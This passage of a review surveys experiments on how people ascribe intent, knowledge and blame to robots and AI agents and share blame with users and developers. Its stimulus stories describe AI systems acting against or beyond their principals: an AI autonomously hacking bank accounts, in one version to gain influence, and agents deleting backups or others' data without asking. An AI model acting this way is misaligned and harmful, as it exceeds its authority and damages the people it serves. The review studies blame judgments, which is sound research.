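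In the first set of stories, participants held the robot more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones, but didn't see more intent behind the bad ones. Perhaps people can fault a robot for harm they don't think it intended. But "morally responsible" sounds odd when the result is good, which could lower responsibility ratings in those cases whatever people think of the robot.

The second set reversed the usual asymmetry for both the human and the robot. O'Reilly and colleagues suggest that people default to charitable explanations when a story doesn't mention a guilty state of mind. The clearer question about responsibility probably didn't cause the reversal, because the ratings of intent showed it too.

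This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the chairman experiments. In those experiments, the chairman plainly knows about the harm. If a rewritten story drops that fact along with the other mental language, readers can't tell whether the agent foresaw the result. They will probably assume that it aimed at a good result and caused a bad one by accident. The ACME story described no feelings, but it included data that had suggested the harm, and the usual asymmetry appeared. So readers' judgments may depend more on information about what the agent foresaw than on words about its attitude.

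Removing the mental words also leaves some human-like framing in place. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) distinguishes between whether people strongly associate the verb with human activity and whether the sentence presents the AI as the one acting. Someone describing the disk-space agent could write that it "knew the folder held backups and didn't care" or that it "deleted a folder of backups". The second description has no mental verb but still presents the agent as the one acting. To avoid both features, the writer could say that the engineer's clean-up job removed the folder.

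### The polluted groundwater

The most fully reported comparison of a robot with other agents is in *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021). Stuart and Kneer gave 513 people in the United States a story in which Jarvis tends the potato fields of a farming company, Shill & Co. Jarvis uses a new fertiliser to increase the yield, and the fertiliser pollutes the local groundwater as a side effect.

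Three details of the story varied. Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company called Jarvis Ltd., or a robot with artificial intelligence that makes its own decisions. Jarvis either knew about the pollution or didn't. The next season was either dry, in which case the pollution was severe and many people fell seriously ill, or rainy, in which case the fertiliser washed away and nobody did. Each participant read one of the 12 resulting versions.

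The experiment compares a danger that ends in harm with the same danger when luck prevents the harm. The fertiliser doesn't improve the water in any version, so the experiment can't show whether the side-effect asymmetry holds for robots. In legal terms, a Jarvis who knows about the fertiliser pollutes the water knowingly but is at most reckless about people's health, because whether anyone falls ill depends on the weather.

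Participants rated from 1 to 7 how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, and how much they agreed that Jarvis "knew he would pollute the groundwater" and "wanted to". In an earlier version of the paper, Stuart and Kneer predicted that people would blame the human most and the robot least, because they would hesitate to say that a robot knew anything.

For all three agents, average agreement was above the midpoint when the story said that Jarvis knew and below it when the story said that he didn't. The type of agent made no reliable overall difference to ratings of knowledge, desire or wrongness. Setting aside the other factors, whether Jarvis knew accounted for about 19% of the variation in wrongness and 22% of the variation in blame, while the type of agent accounted for 0.1% and 4%.

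Readers gave higher ratings of desire when Jarvis knew about the pollution, but the averages were still below the midpoint of the scale. Readers therefore distinguished what the robot knew from what it wanted, much as they did for the employee.

The paper doesn't report the rating that would connect most directly with the chairman story. The earlier version lists a question about whether Jarvis "intentionally polluted the groundwater" but gives no results for it, and the published version omits the question. The published version introduces Jarvis as a robot "which can make its own decisions", while the earlier one says "who can take his own decisions". The words "who" and "his" may have made it easier for readers to think of the robot as a person.

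### Whether people mean "knew" literally

When people agree that a robot "knew" something, they may only be speaking loosely, as they do when they say a car "wants" an oil change. The philosopher Daniel Dennett uses the term "intentional stance" for predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. This can be useful even if the thing has no mind. For example, someone playing chess against a computer can't work through its program or circuits, and can predict its moves better by asking which ones would serve its aims.

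Stuart and Kneer considered two ways in which this habit might lead to blame. People might use mental language without much thought and withdraw it if they paid attention, or they might mean it. To find out which, the researchers showed participants the story again with four statements on one screen: that Jarvis knew about the pollution, that Jarvis "knew" about it in quotation marks, that Jarvis had information about it, and that Jarvis was aware of it. Someone who meant the word only loosely could now favour the quotation marks or the statement about information. Participants did not favour these options noticeably more for the robot than for the employee or the company, and Stuart and Kneer conclude that people really ascribe knowledge to robots.

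The test is not decisive, because participants rated each statement separately. They could agree with all four, and anyone who knows a fact also has information about it. Participants may also have differed over what the quotation marks around a bold word meant. A loose use of the word would be easier to detect if participants had to pick one statement, as in the study by Guglielmo and Malle that offered "knowingly" beside "intentionally".

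Other studies show that people often decline to attribute a mind to a robot when the question lets them. Stuart and Kneer cite a study in which Banks asked people whether a particular robot had a mind, and about 60% said no. In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019) showed 106 Italian speakers 34 photo sequences of the humanoid robot iCub. For each sequence, participants moved a slider between a mechanical explanation, such as calibration or a malfunction, and a mental one, such as curiosity. Their answers leaned towards mechanical explanations, although they also gave a substantial number of mental ones.

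Offering a mechanical explanation doesn't make the measure neutral either. When Marchesi and colleagues asked 14 philosophy graduates to rate draft sentences from 0 (totally mechanistic) to 10 (totally mentalistic), the sentences meant to be mechanical averaged 4.3. The researchers rewrote 15 of the sentence pairs before the study. Purposeful-looking behaviour is evidently hard to describe without implying a mind.

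### Less blame after harm

In the groundwater experiment, the robot got less blame than the employee or the company when people fell ill. It also got less blame than a robot whose fertiliser washed away harmlessly. Stuart and Kneer call this second result the inverse outcome effect, because harm usually increases the blame people give a human.

The differences between the robot and the other agents after harm were clear, but the evidence for a difference between the harmful robot and the lucky one was weaker. That difference was barely statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and narrowly missed significance when it didn't (p = 0.078). Each robot version had only about 45 readers. Ratings of what the robot knew dropped similarly after harm, but that drop also narrowly missed significance.

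Kneer and Stuart did not reproduce the effect in a follow-up with the same farm and a similar fertiliser. They again varied whether anyone came to harm, but this made no reliable difference to how much people blamed the robot (p = 0.42). In contrast, a study by Hong that they cite in *Guilty Artificial Minds* found that people blamed AI drivers more than human drivers for the same accidents, and that this difference grew as the harm became worse. The safest conclusion from the groundwater story is that harm did not increase blame for the robot, and whether harm lowers blame is doubtful.

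Stuart and Kneer suspect that the effect, if real, occurs because people look for a human to hold responsible once someone has been hurt. In the earlier version of their paper, they add that blame may be a way of teaching. People would blame a lucky robot to make it more careful, but after real harm they would blame the person whose behaviour they most want to change. The experiment can't test either idea because it included no questions about the people who owned or built the robot.

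Stuart and Kneer also warn that a robot that learns from people's reproaches might come to prefer riskier actions if they bring it less blame. This would happen only if people consistently blamed robots less for worse outcomes, and the later experiment gives little reason to expect that.

### When a robot seems reckless

The follow-up was about recklessness, so the story no longer said that the fertiliser would certainly pollute the water. Jarvis, now always a robot, is aware of a 20% probability of pollution and uses the fertiliser anyway. Kneer and Stuart gave 347 participants one of three descriptions of its abilities:

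- The unsophisticated robot has concepts such as potato, dollar and yield, but not pollution or human health.
- The semi-sophisticated robot has those two concepts as well. It can talk with people, and it forms and tests hypotheses about what they are thinking, an ability that psychologists call theory of mind.
- The sophisticated robot has all of this and something like emotions. It learns about distress, for example, by associating it with a low battery or an overheated motor.

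Participants were much less likely to say that the unsophisticated robot knew it was putting people's health at risk, and they blamed it less. They judged the other two robots alike, so imitating emotion made no difference. Kneer and Stuart conclude that people regard a machine as reckless only if they think it has theory of mind.

However, the semi-sophisticated robot differs from the unsophisticated one in several ways, and the simplest difference may be enough to explain the result. The question was whether the robot knew that it was endangering people's health. A robot with no concept of human health can't know that, whatever it understands about minds. To isolate the effect of theory of mind, an experiment would need a robot that understands pollution and illness but can't model what people think.

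Participants rated the use of the fertiliser as about equally wrong for all three robots. Kneer and Stuart find this curious, because it allows an action to be wrong without anyone being to blame. Participants may have been judging the use of a dangerous fertiliser, regardless of who or what spread it.

A current language model can explain how polluted groundwater harms people. Based on this experiment, readers would probably group it with the more sophisticated robots and be willing to call it reckless. But participants did not judge a language model, and the story told them exactly which concepts the robot had.

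### Mishaps and ambiguous behaviour

Readers of the farm stories learn what Jarvis knows, but people often see a machine do something odd or clumsy without being told what it knows. Several studies suggest that in such cases, people are at least as ready to see purpose in a robot's behavior as in a person's.

In *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017) showed 90 Swedish university students pictures of "Ellis" in a kitchen. About half saw a woman and the rest saw a humanoid robot. Each student rated eight short scenes, such as mopping the floor, making a fantastic cake, burning the cake and breaking a glass. On a scale from 1 to 7, ratings of intent averaged 4.14 for the human and 4.16 for the robot.

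For both agents, participants rated the desirable scenes as much more intentional than the undesirable ones. This looks like the reversed asymmetry that O'Reilly and colleagues found, and the likely reason is that people usually make a cake on purpose and burn it by accident. Neither result is a side effect that the cook foresaw and accepted.

The robot's mishaps did seem slightly more purposeful than the human's. Participants rated how plausible it was that a conscious goal had caused each behaviour:

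| Scene | Human | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Burns the cake | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Breaks a glass | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Lies about having cooked dinner | 5.8 | 5.4 |

Even the robot's ratings for burning the cake and breaking the glass are low, so most people still saw accidents. The paper's results section reports lower intent ratings for the robot than for the human in three of the four undesirable scenes, but its discussion reports higher ones. The goal ratings and the overall averages both support the discussion. The averages imply a mean for undesirable scenes of about 3.3 for the robot and 2.9 for the human.

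Zerka (2023), in *Intentionality Attribution to Social Robots*, studied intentionality bias, the tendency to assume that someone did something ambiguous on purpose. The dissertation compared humans with robots that had few or many human-like features, and put some participants under time pressure to strengthen the bias. For ambiguous accidental behaviour, the bias was at least as strong for robots as for humans. Zerka suggests that people see robots as deliberate, programmed machines. People may therefore expect whatever a robot does to be what it was set up to do, whereas a person can trip or forget.

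People may not mean quite the same thing by "on purpose" when they describe a robot. A participant who says that a robot knocked over a cup intentionally could mean only that its program produced the movement. That would be a judgment about the robot's design, and it wouldn't show whether the participant thought the robot wanted to spill the drink.

How people judge a robot's intent also depends on the kind of mistake it makes. *Exploring the Influence of Human-Likeness on Attributing Intentionality to Robot Errors* (Esposito, Rossi and Rossi, 2025) reviews experiments in which people drew markedly stronger conclusions about humanoid robots' intentions when the robots cheated at games. In a musical task with the robot iCub, people treated an obviously mechanical fault as a design glitch, but a more human-like slip kept them thinking of the robot in mental terms. Cheating may be a special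 case because it usually helps the cheater win, so it comes with an obvious motive that a random fault lacks.

Esposito and colleagues write that no study has compared a human-like robot and a mechanical one making the same error. Zerka's comparison of robots with few and many human-like features comes close, as does Kegel and Ghanem's work on side effects, although a side effect is not always an error.

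### Attitudes and reputations

People can also read too much into a robot's behaviour by treating it as evidence of a settled attitude. Psychologists call this the correspondence bias when people do it to one another. In the classic demonstration, a speaker is told which side to argue, and listeners still tend to think the speaker believes the argument.

In *Does the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots?*, Edwards and Edwards (2022) repeated the experiment with 231 American adults, all of whom supported legalising medical marijuana. Each watched a one-minute speech for or against legalisation, given by a person or by Pepper, a humanoid robot. The introduction said either that the speaker had chosen the position or that it had been assigned. Participants then rated what the speaker truly believed, from 1 (opposes legalisation) to 7 (supports it).

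| Speaker | Speech in favour | Speech against |
|---|---|---|
| Human, chose the position | 5.72 | 3.81 |
| Human, assigned the position | 5.31 | 4.00 |
| Robot, chose the position | 5.91 | 2.62 |
| Robot, assigned the position | 5.63 | 2.48 |

Participants barely considered whether the speaker, robot or human, had been assigned the speech. They drew stronger conclusions about the robot than about the human, especially when it argued for the unpopular side, and were more confident in them. But they did take the assignment into account when they rated how likeable, competent and trustworthy the robot seemed. It made a better impression when it had been told to give the unpopular speech than when it had chosen to. Participants did not make this adjustment for the human.

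Edwards and Edwards suggest an explanation that would make these answers consistent. People may think that a programmed machine has no private opinions behind its words, so whatever it says is its attitude. They would then be taking the robot's situation fully into account, even though their ratings make it look as if they ignored it. If so, people who say that a coding agent "has a careless attitude" after it deletes some backups may mean only that it is the kind of system that deletes backups.

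What people have heard about a robot can also affect how intentional they think its behaviour is. *Neural dynamics of mental state attribution to social robot faces* (Maier, Leonhardt and colleagues, 2025) paired photographs of real humanoid robots with invented stories. The stories were bad (a robot reported children to the secret police), neutral (it assembled warehouse orders) or good (it taught social skills to autistic people). In the second of two experiments, 30 participants rated each robot's behaviour from −50 for mechanistic to 50 for intentional. The average rating was −7, slightly on the mechanistic side. Robots with bad stories scored about 10 points higher than those with neutral ones, while good stories made no reliable difference.

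This resembles the side-effect asymmetry, but informing on children is the robot's task, not a side effect of it. In recordings of brain activity, the bad stories changed an early response associated with seeing faces and a later one associated with evaluating what the face means, but not the fast emotional response that similar stories about humans usually affect. This complicates theories based on emotion, because participants saw more intent in the bad robots without that fast response, although the later response could reflect a slower emotional reaction.

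People who see more intent in a bad robot don't always see more of a mind in it. Stuart and Kneer cite an experiment by Swiderska and Küster in which people were less likely to attribute mental states to malevolent robots than to benevolent ones. People did the same with cruel humans, a pattern researchers call dehumanisation.

### Why the results differ

Appearance explains some of the disagreement, but people do not always judge more human-like robots more harshly. Esposito and colleagues cite brain-imaging work in which regions involved in thinking about other minds were more active when a robot was more human-like. But in an experiment by Malle and colleagues, which Stuart and Kneer describe, people blamed a humanoid robot about as much as a human for refusing to sacrifice one person to save several, and they blamed less human-like machines more. Perhaps people expect a mechanical-looking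 robot to do whatever saves the most people.

The wording of a story can influence readers' answers as much as the robot in it. Readers of the groundwater story were told that Jarvis "knows this", and they may have agreed that the robot knew for that reason, as if answering a comprehension question. Their agreement shows that people will accept a story about a robot with knowledge, but not that they would infer knowledge from the robot's behaviour. The kitchen scenes and the ambiguous accidents come closer to testing that inference.

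*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks, warns that talk of a self-driving car's "poor judgment" can draw attention away from the company behind it. The experiments on wording support the idea that such phrases affect moral judgment. They also suggest that part of this effect is not specific to machines, because people became more generous to the human agent too when O'Reilly and colleagues removed the mental language.

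The questions differ even more than the stories. Kegel and Ghanem asked about intent, the groundwater experiment has results on knowledge, desire, wrongness and blame, and Edwards and Edwards measured a presumed opinion. A person could consistently say that a robot knew about a harm, didn't want it, caused it because of its program and deserves some blame. Much of the apparent conflict between the experiments therefore comes from comparing answers to different questions. The remaining conflict is about intent. With the usual kind of side-effect story, Kegel and Ghanem found the asymmetry for an android but not for a humanoid, and O'Reilly and colleagues didn't find it for their robot.

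The two null results agree with each other. They could mean that people see less of an attitude in a visible machine, or that there were too few participants to detect a smaller gap. A study that told the same story about a human, a company, a humanoid and an android, and let participants answer "knowingly", would settle more than another comparison of one robot with a person.

### Agents that leave a record

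Most of these experiments use robots with faces and bodies. An AI agent that deletes a folder has no face or body, and the person judging it may see only text in a terminal window. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) uses a software system that hacks bank accounts after a user asks it to generate money, but participants still learn what happened from a short story.

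None of these experiments showed participants a record of a current software agent's work and asked whether the agent had caused a side effect intentionally. Real agents often leave a record of the commands they ran, the files they opened and the errors they received. Many also produce a chain of thought, the written reasoning that comes before or between their actions.

A record could push judgments either way. If it showed that the disk-space agent never listed the folder's contents, readers might stop thinking that the agent knew about the backups. But in work by Shank and DeSanti that Stuart and Kneer cite, adding information about an AI system's algorithm led people to attribute more mental states to the system and blame it more. Edwards and Edwards mention a similar result, in which people given details of how a robot made decisions thought it was doing more thinking.

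A chain of thought adds a further problem, because it can describe the agent's mental states in the first person. If the agent's reasoning includes "I know this folder may hold backups, but I need the space", it reads much like the chairman's speech. But that sentence is also output, and whether it describes what caused the deletion is an open question. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on scheming by AI models, advises caution with mental terms for this reason. It gives the example of deception, which requires an agent to mislead another while holding accurate beliefs itself. A misleading answer alone doesn't show that the agent had those beliefs.

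An experimenter could use the disk-space case to test the effect of such records. One group would see only the commands, a second would see the commands and the agent's reasoning, and a third would read a plain summary. Half of each group would get the version with backups and half the version with hidden malware. If seeing the reasoning widened the gap in rated intent between the two versions, the agent's own words would have some of the effect that the chairman's "I don't care at all" has in the original story.

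## Experiments on sharing blame between the AI, its user and its developer

When a coding agent deletes a company's only backups, people could blame the agent, the engineer who asked it to free some space, the developer who built it, or the company for keeping a single copy. An experiment in which people judge only a robot can't show how judgments of these parties affect one another, including whether blaming the machine reduces blame on the people around it.

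### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. As Kneer and Christen (2024) explain in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, the argument is that people are to blame only for what they can control. The users, owners and designers of a learning machine can't fully control or predict it, so some of its harmful actions are not their fault, and blaming the machine makes no sense either.

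Robert Sparrow applied the argument to war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. In his view, the programmer and the commanding officer may both be blameless, just as parents are not to blame for what their grown-up children do. He also argues that no one can punish a machine, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that states should prohibit such weapons. Some critics deny that there is a gap in responsibility. Nyholm, for example, argues that supervisors sometimes have to answer for their subordinates, including subordinates that are machines.

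John Danaher added the psychological claim that when an agent causes harm, people want to hold somebody responsible and punish them. If nobody deserves punishment, they may blame a programmer who took every precaution. They may also blame the machine and overlook a careless programmer, and companies could encourage this. Experiments can test Danaher's prediction about whom people will blame, though they can't settle who deserves it.

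### A request for money

María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado ran the most detailed experiments on how people share blame between an AI, its user and its developer, the five studies in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. Participants from Britain and the United States read that a widely used AI system had hacked hundreds of accounts at a bank after a conversation with a user called Henry Brown. In the scenario, the bank and its clients lost millions of dollars.

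Participants rated Brown and the AI separately, on scales from 0 to 100, on how far each had caused the losses, how much blame each deserved and how far each could have foreseen the outcome. They also judged how likely the losses would have been without each one's contribution. The ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total, so a participant could give both Brown and the AI full blame.

In the scenario for Study 1, which had 50 participants, Brown asked the AI to "generate money quickly". The AI considered various options and decided by itself to hack the accounts. Mean blame was 78.4 for the AI and 45 for Brown. Participants also saw the AI as more of a cause (80.4 against 42.2) and better able to foresee the outcome (67.9 against 38.1), and they thought the losses would have been less likely without the AI than without Brown. Of their written explanations for the ratings, 26% mentioned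 intent or foreseeability, 20% autonomy and 18% a broken norm.

Study 2 varied how much the AI decided for itself, with about 160 people divided among three versions.

| Who chose what | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the hacking | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| The user chose the goal and the AI chose the hacking | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| The AI chose both | 73.2 | 49.4 |

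Most of the blame moved to Brown when he told the AI to break into the bank. Carro and Lagnado attribute this to autonomy, since an AI that carries out an order seems to have less choice. The study's wording may have contributed, because only this version introduced Brown as "a malicious user". He had also done something plainly wrong in this version, which would make people blame him more whatever they thought of the AI's autonomy.

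The last row is more puzzling. In that version, Brown only told the AI that he had political plans and wanted money for a campaign. The AI concluded that money would increase its own influence, and it hacked the bank for that reason. It is hard to see what Brown did to deserve blame, yet his mean rating was still 49.4, almost the same as when he asked the AI to make money. Some people may give a middling score to anyone whose part in a story is unclear. If so, a mean of 45 or 50 doesn't show that they thought Brown was half to blame. Ratings also varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 35 points in this version.

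### When the human and the AI swap places

In Study 3, the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. In one version, the AI told him to make money by breaking into the bank. In the other, it told him only to make money, and the hacking was his idea. Combining these ratings with those from Study 2 shows how much blame a human and an AI each received for the same role.

| Part in the story | Blame for an AI | Blame for a human |
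|---|---|---|
| Orders the hacking | 57.3 | 86.7 |
| Carries out the order | 47.4 | 87.1 |
| Asks only for money | 25.9 | 49.7 |
| Decides to hack | 73.7 | 93.9 |

The human got more blame than the AI in every role. The two figures in each row come from different groups, but every participant rated one human and one AI, so both groups made similar comparisons. The difference was largest, at about 40 points, for the one who carried out the order. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people expect a human to be able to refuse an order, so a human who obeys seems to share the order's aim. If so, telling participants that the AI had refused similar requests before should increase the blame it gets.

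*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found that participants blamed norm-breakers more, and that this effect was no different for machines than for humans. Its three studies, with 628 participants, used stories about automated driving, medicine and military decisions. In each, a human and a machine acted independently, and either could break a norm or keep to it.

The relationship between the two agents may explain part of the disagreement. In the bank story, one agent instructs the other, so participants have to consider whether the second could have refused. In the stories Meier and colleagues used, neither agent works for the other. The bank results partly fit this explanation, because the human and the AI get the most similar blame when each decides to hack without an order. Even then, the human gets 20 points more.

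Research on cars is divided too. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* summarises a study in which almost 5,000 people judged accidents in cars that a human and a machine drove together. When both drivers made mistakes, participants blamed the human more. But *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites another study in which people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every kind of situation it covered. People don't seem to have a general rule about whether a human or a machine deserves more blame for the same mistake.

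### Adding the developer

Study 4, with 159 participants, added the AI's developer and made it partly at fault in both versions. When Brown ordered the hacking, the developer had already learned from its own tests that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks, and had released it anyway to beat its competitors. When the hacking was the AI's idea, the developer had not tested it properly, and Brown had left the AI running while he went grocery shopping.

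| Who chose the hacking | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI | Blame for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | 87.5 | 49.2 | 77.8 |
| The AI | 36.4 | 68.5 | 82.2 |

Participants blamed the developer heavily in both versions, even though the developer was furthest from the hacking. When the hacking was the AI's idea, they blamed the developer reliably more than the AI. Carro and Lagnado write in their discussion that participants judged the AI "significantly more blameworthy", but this is true only compared with the user.

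The developer who ignored a warning seems closer to recklessness, and the one who never tested properly closer to negligence. Participants rated the first as better placed to foresee the harm (80.8 against 61.7), but they blamed the two about equally. The distinction may still affect blame, because the developer who ignored a warning appeared beside a malicious user, who may have drawn some blame away. The study also had no careful developer, so it can't show how much people blame a company simply for having built the AI.

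When the hacking was the AI's idea, Brown's blame fell from 49.7 in Study 2 to 36.4 in Study 4, which added a developer. The AI's own blame did not change reliably. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a human to the story affects judgments only of other humans. The evidence for this is thin. Brown's drop was barely significant (p = 0.044) and not reliably larger than the AI's. The stories also differed in that Study 2 mentioned Brown's political campaign and Study 4 did not. Study 1 left the campaign out too, and Brown's blame there was 45, less than nine points higher than in Study 4. Chance could easily produce that difference in groups this small. However, the shopping trip gave participants a new reason to blame Brown, which may have hidden a larger drop.

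Adding a developer to the story did not reduce the blame on a guilty user. When Brown ordered the hacking, his blame was 86.7 without a developer and 87.5 with one.

### Splitting the AI in two

Many AI agents combine a language model with software that carries out its plans. In Study 5, Carro and Lagnado told 160 people that the AI had two such parts. The language model interpreted Brown's request and worked out the steps. An "agentic tool" then took people's login details and transferred the money.

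When Brown had ordered the hacking, he got 92.9 points of blame, and the AI's language model and tool each got just under 50. When the AI had chosen to hack, Brown got 28.2 points, the model 69.9 and the tool 79.3. The tool got more blame than the model, although the model had directed it to hack the accounts and an engineer would probably look for the fault in the model first. Participants seem to have preferred to blame whoever was closest to the harm, a pattern that also appears in earlier research on chains of human agents.

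Participants also blamed Brown less when the AI was split into two parts, giving him 28.2, compared with 45 in Study 1 for the same request. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants spread responsibility over more parties, leaving less for him. But the added detail about how the AI reached its plan may instead have made it clearer that he played no part in choosing it. A study that described the AI's inner workings at the same length, without dividing it into two parts, would help separate these explanations.

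They also report that participants rated the divided AI as less of a cause than the undivided one (68.7 against 79.5). By their description, the divided AI's score should be the average of the ratings for its two parts, but 68.7 is the language model's rating alone. Averaging it with the tool's 78.4 gives 73.5, so the real difference is smaller than the one they tested.

### Hacking as a chosen means

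Carro and Lagnado measured participants' judgments of cause, blame, foreseeability and counterfactuals. They discuss intention when explaining their results, but they did not ask participants whether the AI had hacked the bank intentionally. In the versions where the AI made the choice, participants read that it had "ultimately decided, autonomously" to hack the accounts, which left little doubt that the hacking was deliberate.

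The hacking was also the AI's means of getting money, not a side effect. The losses are closer to a side effect, but they are hard to separate from the theft. The five studies can't test the side-effect asymmetry because no version had a helpful outcome. To test it, a study could have the AI make Brown's money by lawful trading, knowing that its trades would also raise the value of a pension fund in one version and lower it in another.

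### A commander and his pilot

The bank studies also have no version in which one human instructs another, so they can't show whether people blame someone less for giving a task to a machine than for giving it to another human. Kneer and Christen made that comparison with a story close to Sparrow's. General Smith sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory, but the pilot instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. The pilot is either Woods, an experienced human, or EMEX2, an AI that makes its own decisions. The 307 participants, from the United States, Japan and Germany, rated from 1 to 7 how wrong the bombing was and how responsible the pilot and the general were, with separate questions about causal and moral responsibility.

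Participants judged the bombing about equally wrong whether the AI or the human pilot did it. They held the AI pilot less morally responsible than the human one, and this difference was almost twice as large in Germany as in the United States. Overall, the AI's average responsibility rating was still above the midpoint of the scale, although Sparrow had expected people to resist the idea of a morally responsible machine. In Japan, the AI's average was not reliably different from the midpoint.

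In all three countries, people held General Smith more responsible when he sent the AI than when he sent Woods. The average for general and pilot together was about the same in both cases, because the increase for the general roughly offset the decrease for the pilot. This supports Danaher's prediction that people will hold somebody responsible, since Smith had ordered only an attack on a factory. It is also what Nyholm would expect of a supervisor. The results for the general contradict Kneer and Christen's own later statement that people "partly exculpate" commanders who work with an autonomous system, although people did hold him less responsible for sending the AI than they held Woods for dropping the bomb himself.

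### What makes a machine seem more to blame

Dawtry and Callan (2024), in *Hazardous machinery*, found that changing a machine's label is enough to increase how much people blame it for an accident. They wrote 24 short accident stories, including one in which either "an autonomous fabrication robot" or "a fabrication machine" on a production line impales a worker's shoulder with a metal rod. In the first study, 145 people blamed the robot 0.29 points more on a 7-point scale. They also credited it with more agency, meaning abilities such as self-control. A second study gave similar results, and the label had no effect on whether people thought the machine could feel.

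The effect is small, but it appeared even though the stories gave no information about whether the robot had decided anything. The label combines "autonomous" with "robot", so the studies can't show which word matters. In a third study, people blamed a military robot more for killing a civilian when the robot was more sophisticated.

Personal details can have a similar effect. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo told 163 people about an AI that gave high-status people priority for COVID-19 vaccines or kept important news from the public. Some participants read a version in which the AI had a name and personal details, such as Tay, a tall man of 30 who liked hiking and had a dog. They rated the AI as more at fault than the other participants did, by about two-thirds of a point out of 7. They also rated it higher on having a mind, but their average was only 3.0, compared with 2.3 in the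 other group. People can evidently blame a machine more without really believing that it has a mind. The biography may also have drawn their attention to the AI, since the stories didn't describe the humans involved in this way.

When people don't know who caused a problem, they may be less inclined to see a machine as the cause if it seems intelligent. In *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, Kawai, Miyake and colleagues (2023) had 48 people in Japan play a money game with a human, a robot and a computer. Everyone won less than they expected, because the researchers had given them a false average for past players. People saw the robot as less of a cause of their disappointing result the better it seemed at planning and acting, but they held it more responsible the more it seemed able to feel. Neither pattern appeared for the computer.

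Kawai and colleagues had predicted the first result, reasoning that people find it hard to believe an intelligent partner caused a failure. This result does not necessarily contradict Dawtry and Callan, whose stories make it clear which machine injured the worker. People might therefore suspect a capable AI agent less while the cause of an incident is unknown, but blame it more once they have traced the harm to it. However, the evidence from the game consists of correlations in a small sample, and the players were also judging their own part in the result.

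### Intent, outcome and punishment

The harm is the same in every bank story, but blame changes a great deal depending on who chose the crime. People therefore consider what each agent chose as well as how much damage resulted. An experiment has to vary both intent and outcome to compare their importance.

Merz and Terrucha, in *Do Intentions Influence Judgments in Human–AI Decision-Making?*, use a "trembling hand" game to separate intentions from outcomes. In such games, a player chooses an option that makes a fair division of money more or less likely, but chance determines the result, so the division may not match the player's intention. The decision-maker was either a human or an AI, and participants could punish it. In preliminary results, punishment depended mainly on the outcome. Intentions had only a marginal effect, and only when the decision-maker was human. When the outcome was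 unintended, punishment did not differ reliably between humans and AIs.

If the final results agree, people would punish an AI for a bad result whatever it was trying to do. That would fit the evidence on humans that punishment depends more on outcomes than judgments of wrongness do. But in the groundwater experiment, harm did not increase blame for the robot, so a rule about punishment may not apply to blame. An AI in a money game also has no use for the money, so some participants who punished it may have been thinking of the people behind it.

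### Which humans get less blame

People can blame a machine more without blaming the humans involved less. Dawtry and Callan also asked about the manager responsible for the workers' safety. Calling the machine an autonomous robot made people blame it more, but changed their blame of the manager by only 0.03 points, which was not a reliable difference. In the military robot study, people also blamed the humans responsible for safe operation about equally whether the robot was more or less sophisticated.

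The results depend on whether participants rate each party's blame separately or divide responsibility among the parties. In the study with Tay, participants rated the AI, the programmers, the company and the government separately, and giving the AI a personality did not reliably reduce anyone's blame. In Joo's other two studies, participants had to divide 100% of the responsibility. In the first, 180 people judged stories adapted from real incidents, and those who saw more of a mind in the AI gave it a larger share and the company a smaller one. In the second, 101 people read about an AI that showed violent videos to a small child. They gave the company a smaller share when the AI was described as "Tony", who played the guitar and could make intentional decisions, but they did not give smaller shares to the programmer or the team managing the AI.

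When shares must add up to 100%, a larger share for the AI means a smaller one for someone else. The drop in the company's share is therefore the informative result, but the evidence for it is weak. Joo used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction, and the results for both the AI (p = 0.04) and the company (p = 0.045) were barely significant. Neither would be significant in the usual two-sided test. The company also still got more blame than the AI. In the third study by Meier and colleagues, more blame for one agent similarly went with less for the other, whether it was a human or a machine.

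Findings conflict on how people judge someone in charge who delegates a task to a machine. People held General Smith more responsible for sending a machine, but Kneer and Christen cite a study by Feier and colleagues in which superiors escaped punishment more easily when they delegated a task to a machine than to a human. One study measured responsibility and the other punishment, which may explain the difference. People may also judge themselves more kindly than they judge others. Joo cites work by Dong and Bocian in which people tended to hold an AI responsible for their own wrongdoing but not for other people's. A user might therefore blame the AI for an accident that an outsider would blame on the user.

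In a lawsuit, a court may have to divide the fault, but it can't assign any to the AI. Nguyen and colleagues studied such cases with 199 Americans acting as mock jurors. Each judged two of four invented cases of unintentional harm. In one, which resembles the disk-space example, a restaurant owner asks an AI to fix his slow website and gives it the password to a server, without mentioning that a neighbour's shop also keeps its data there. The server is full, so the AI deletes old order and delivery records without asking. Most of them belong to the neighbour, who loses $100,000. The neighbour had set up the shared server without labelling the files and had ignored two emails recommending backups.

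This is a case of unclear scoping, and the neighbour's loss is a side effect. Jurors assigned some fault to the AI in 37% of their judgments of the case. One juror assigned it 65% of the fault because it had deleted important data "without checking with anyone first". Across all four cases, 36% of the jurors who passed a comprehension check blamed the AI at least once. Their tendency to blame the AI was at most weakly related to how much of a mind they saw in AI, but they were asked about the AI systems they use in daily life, not the one in the story.

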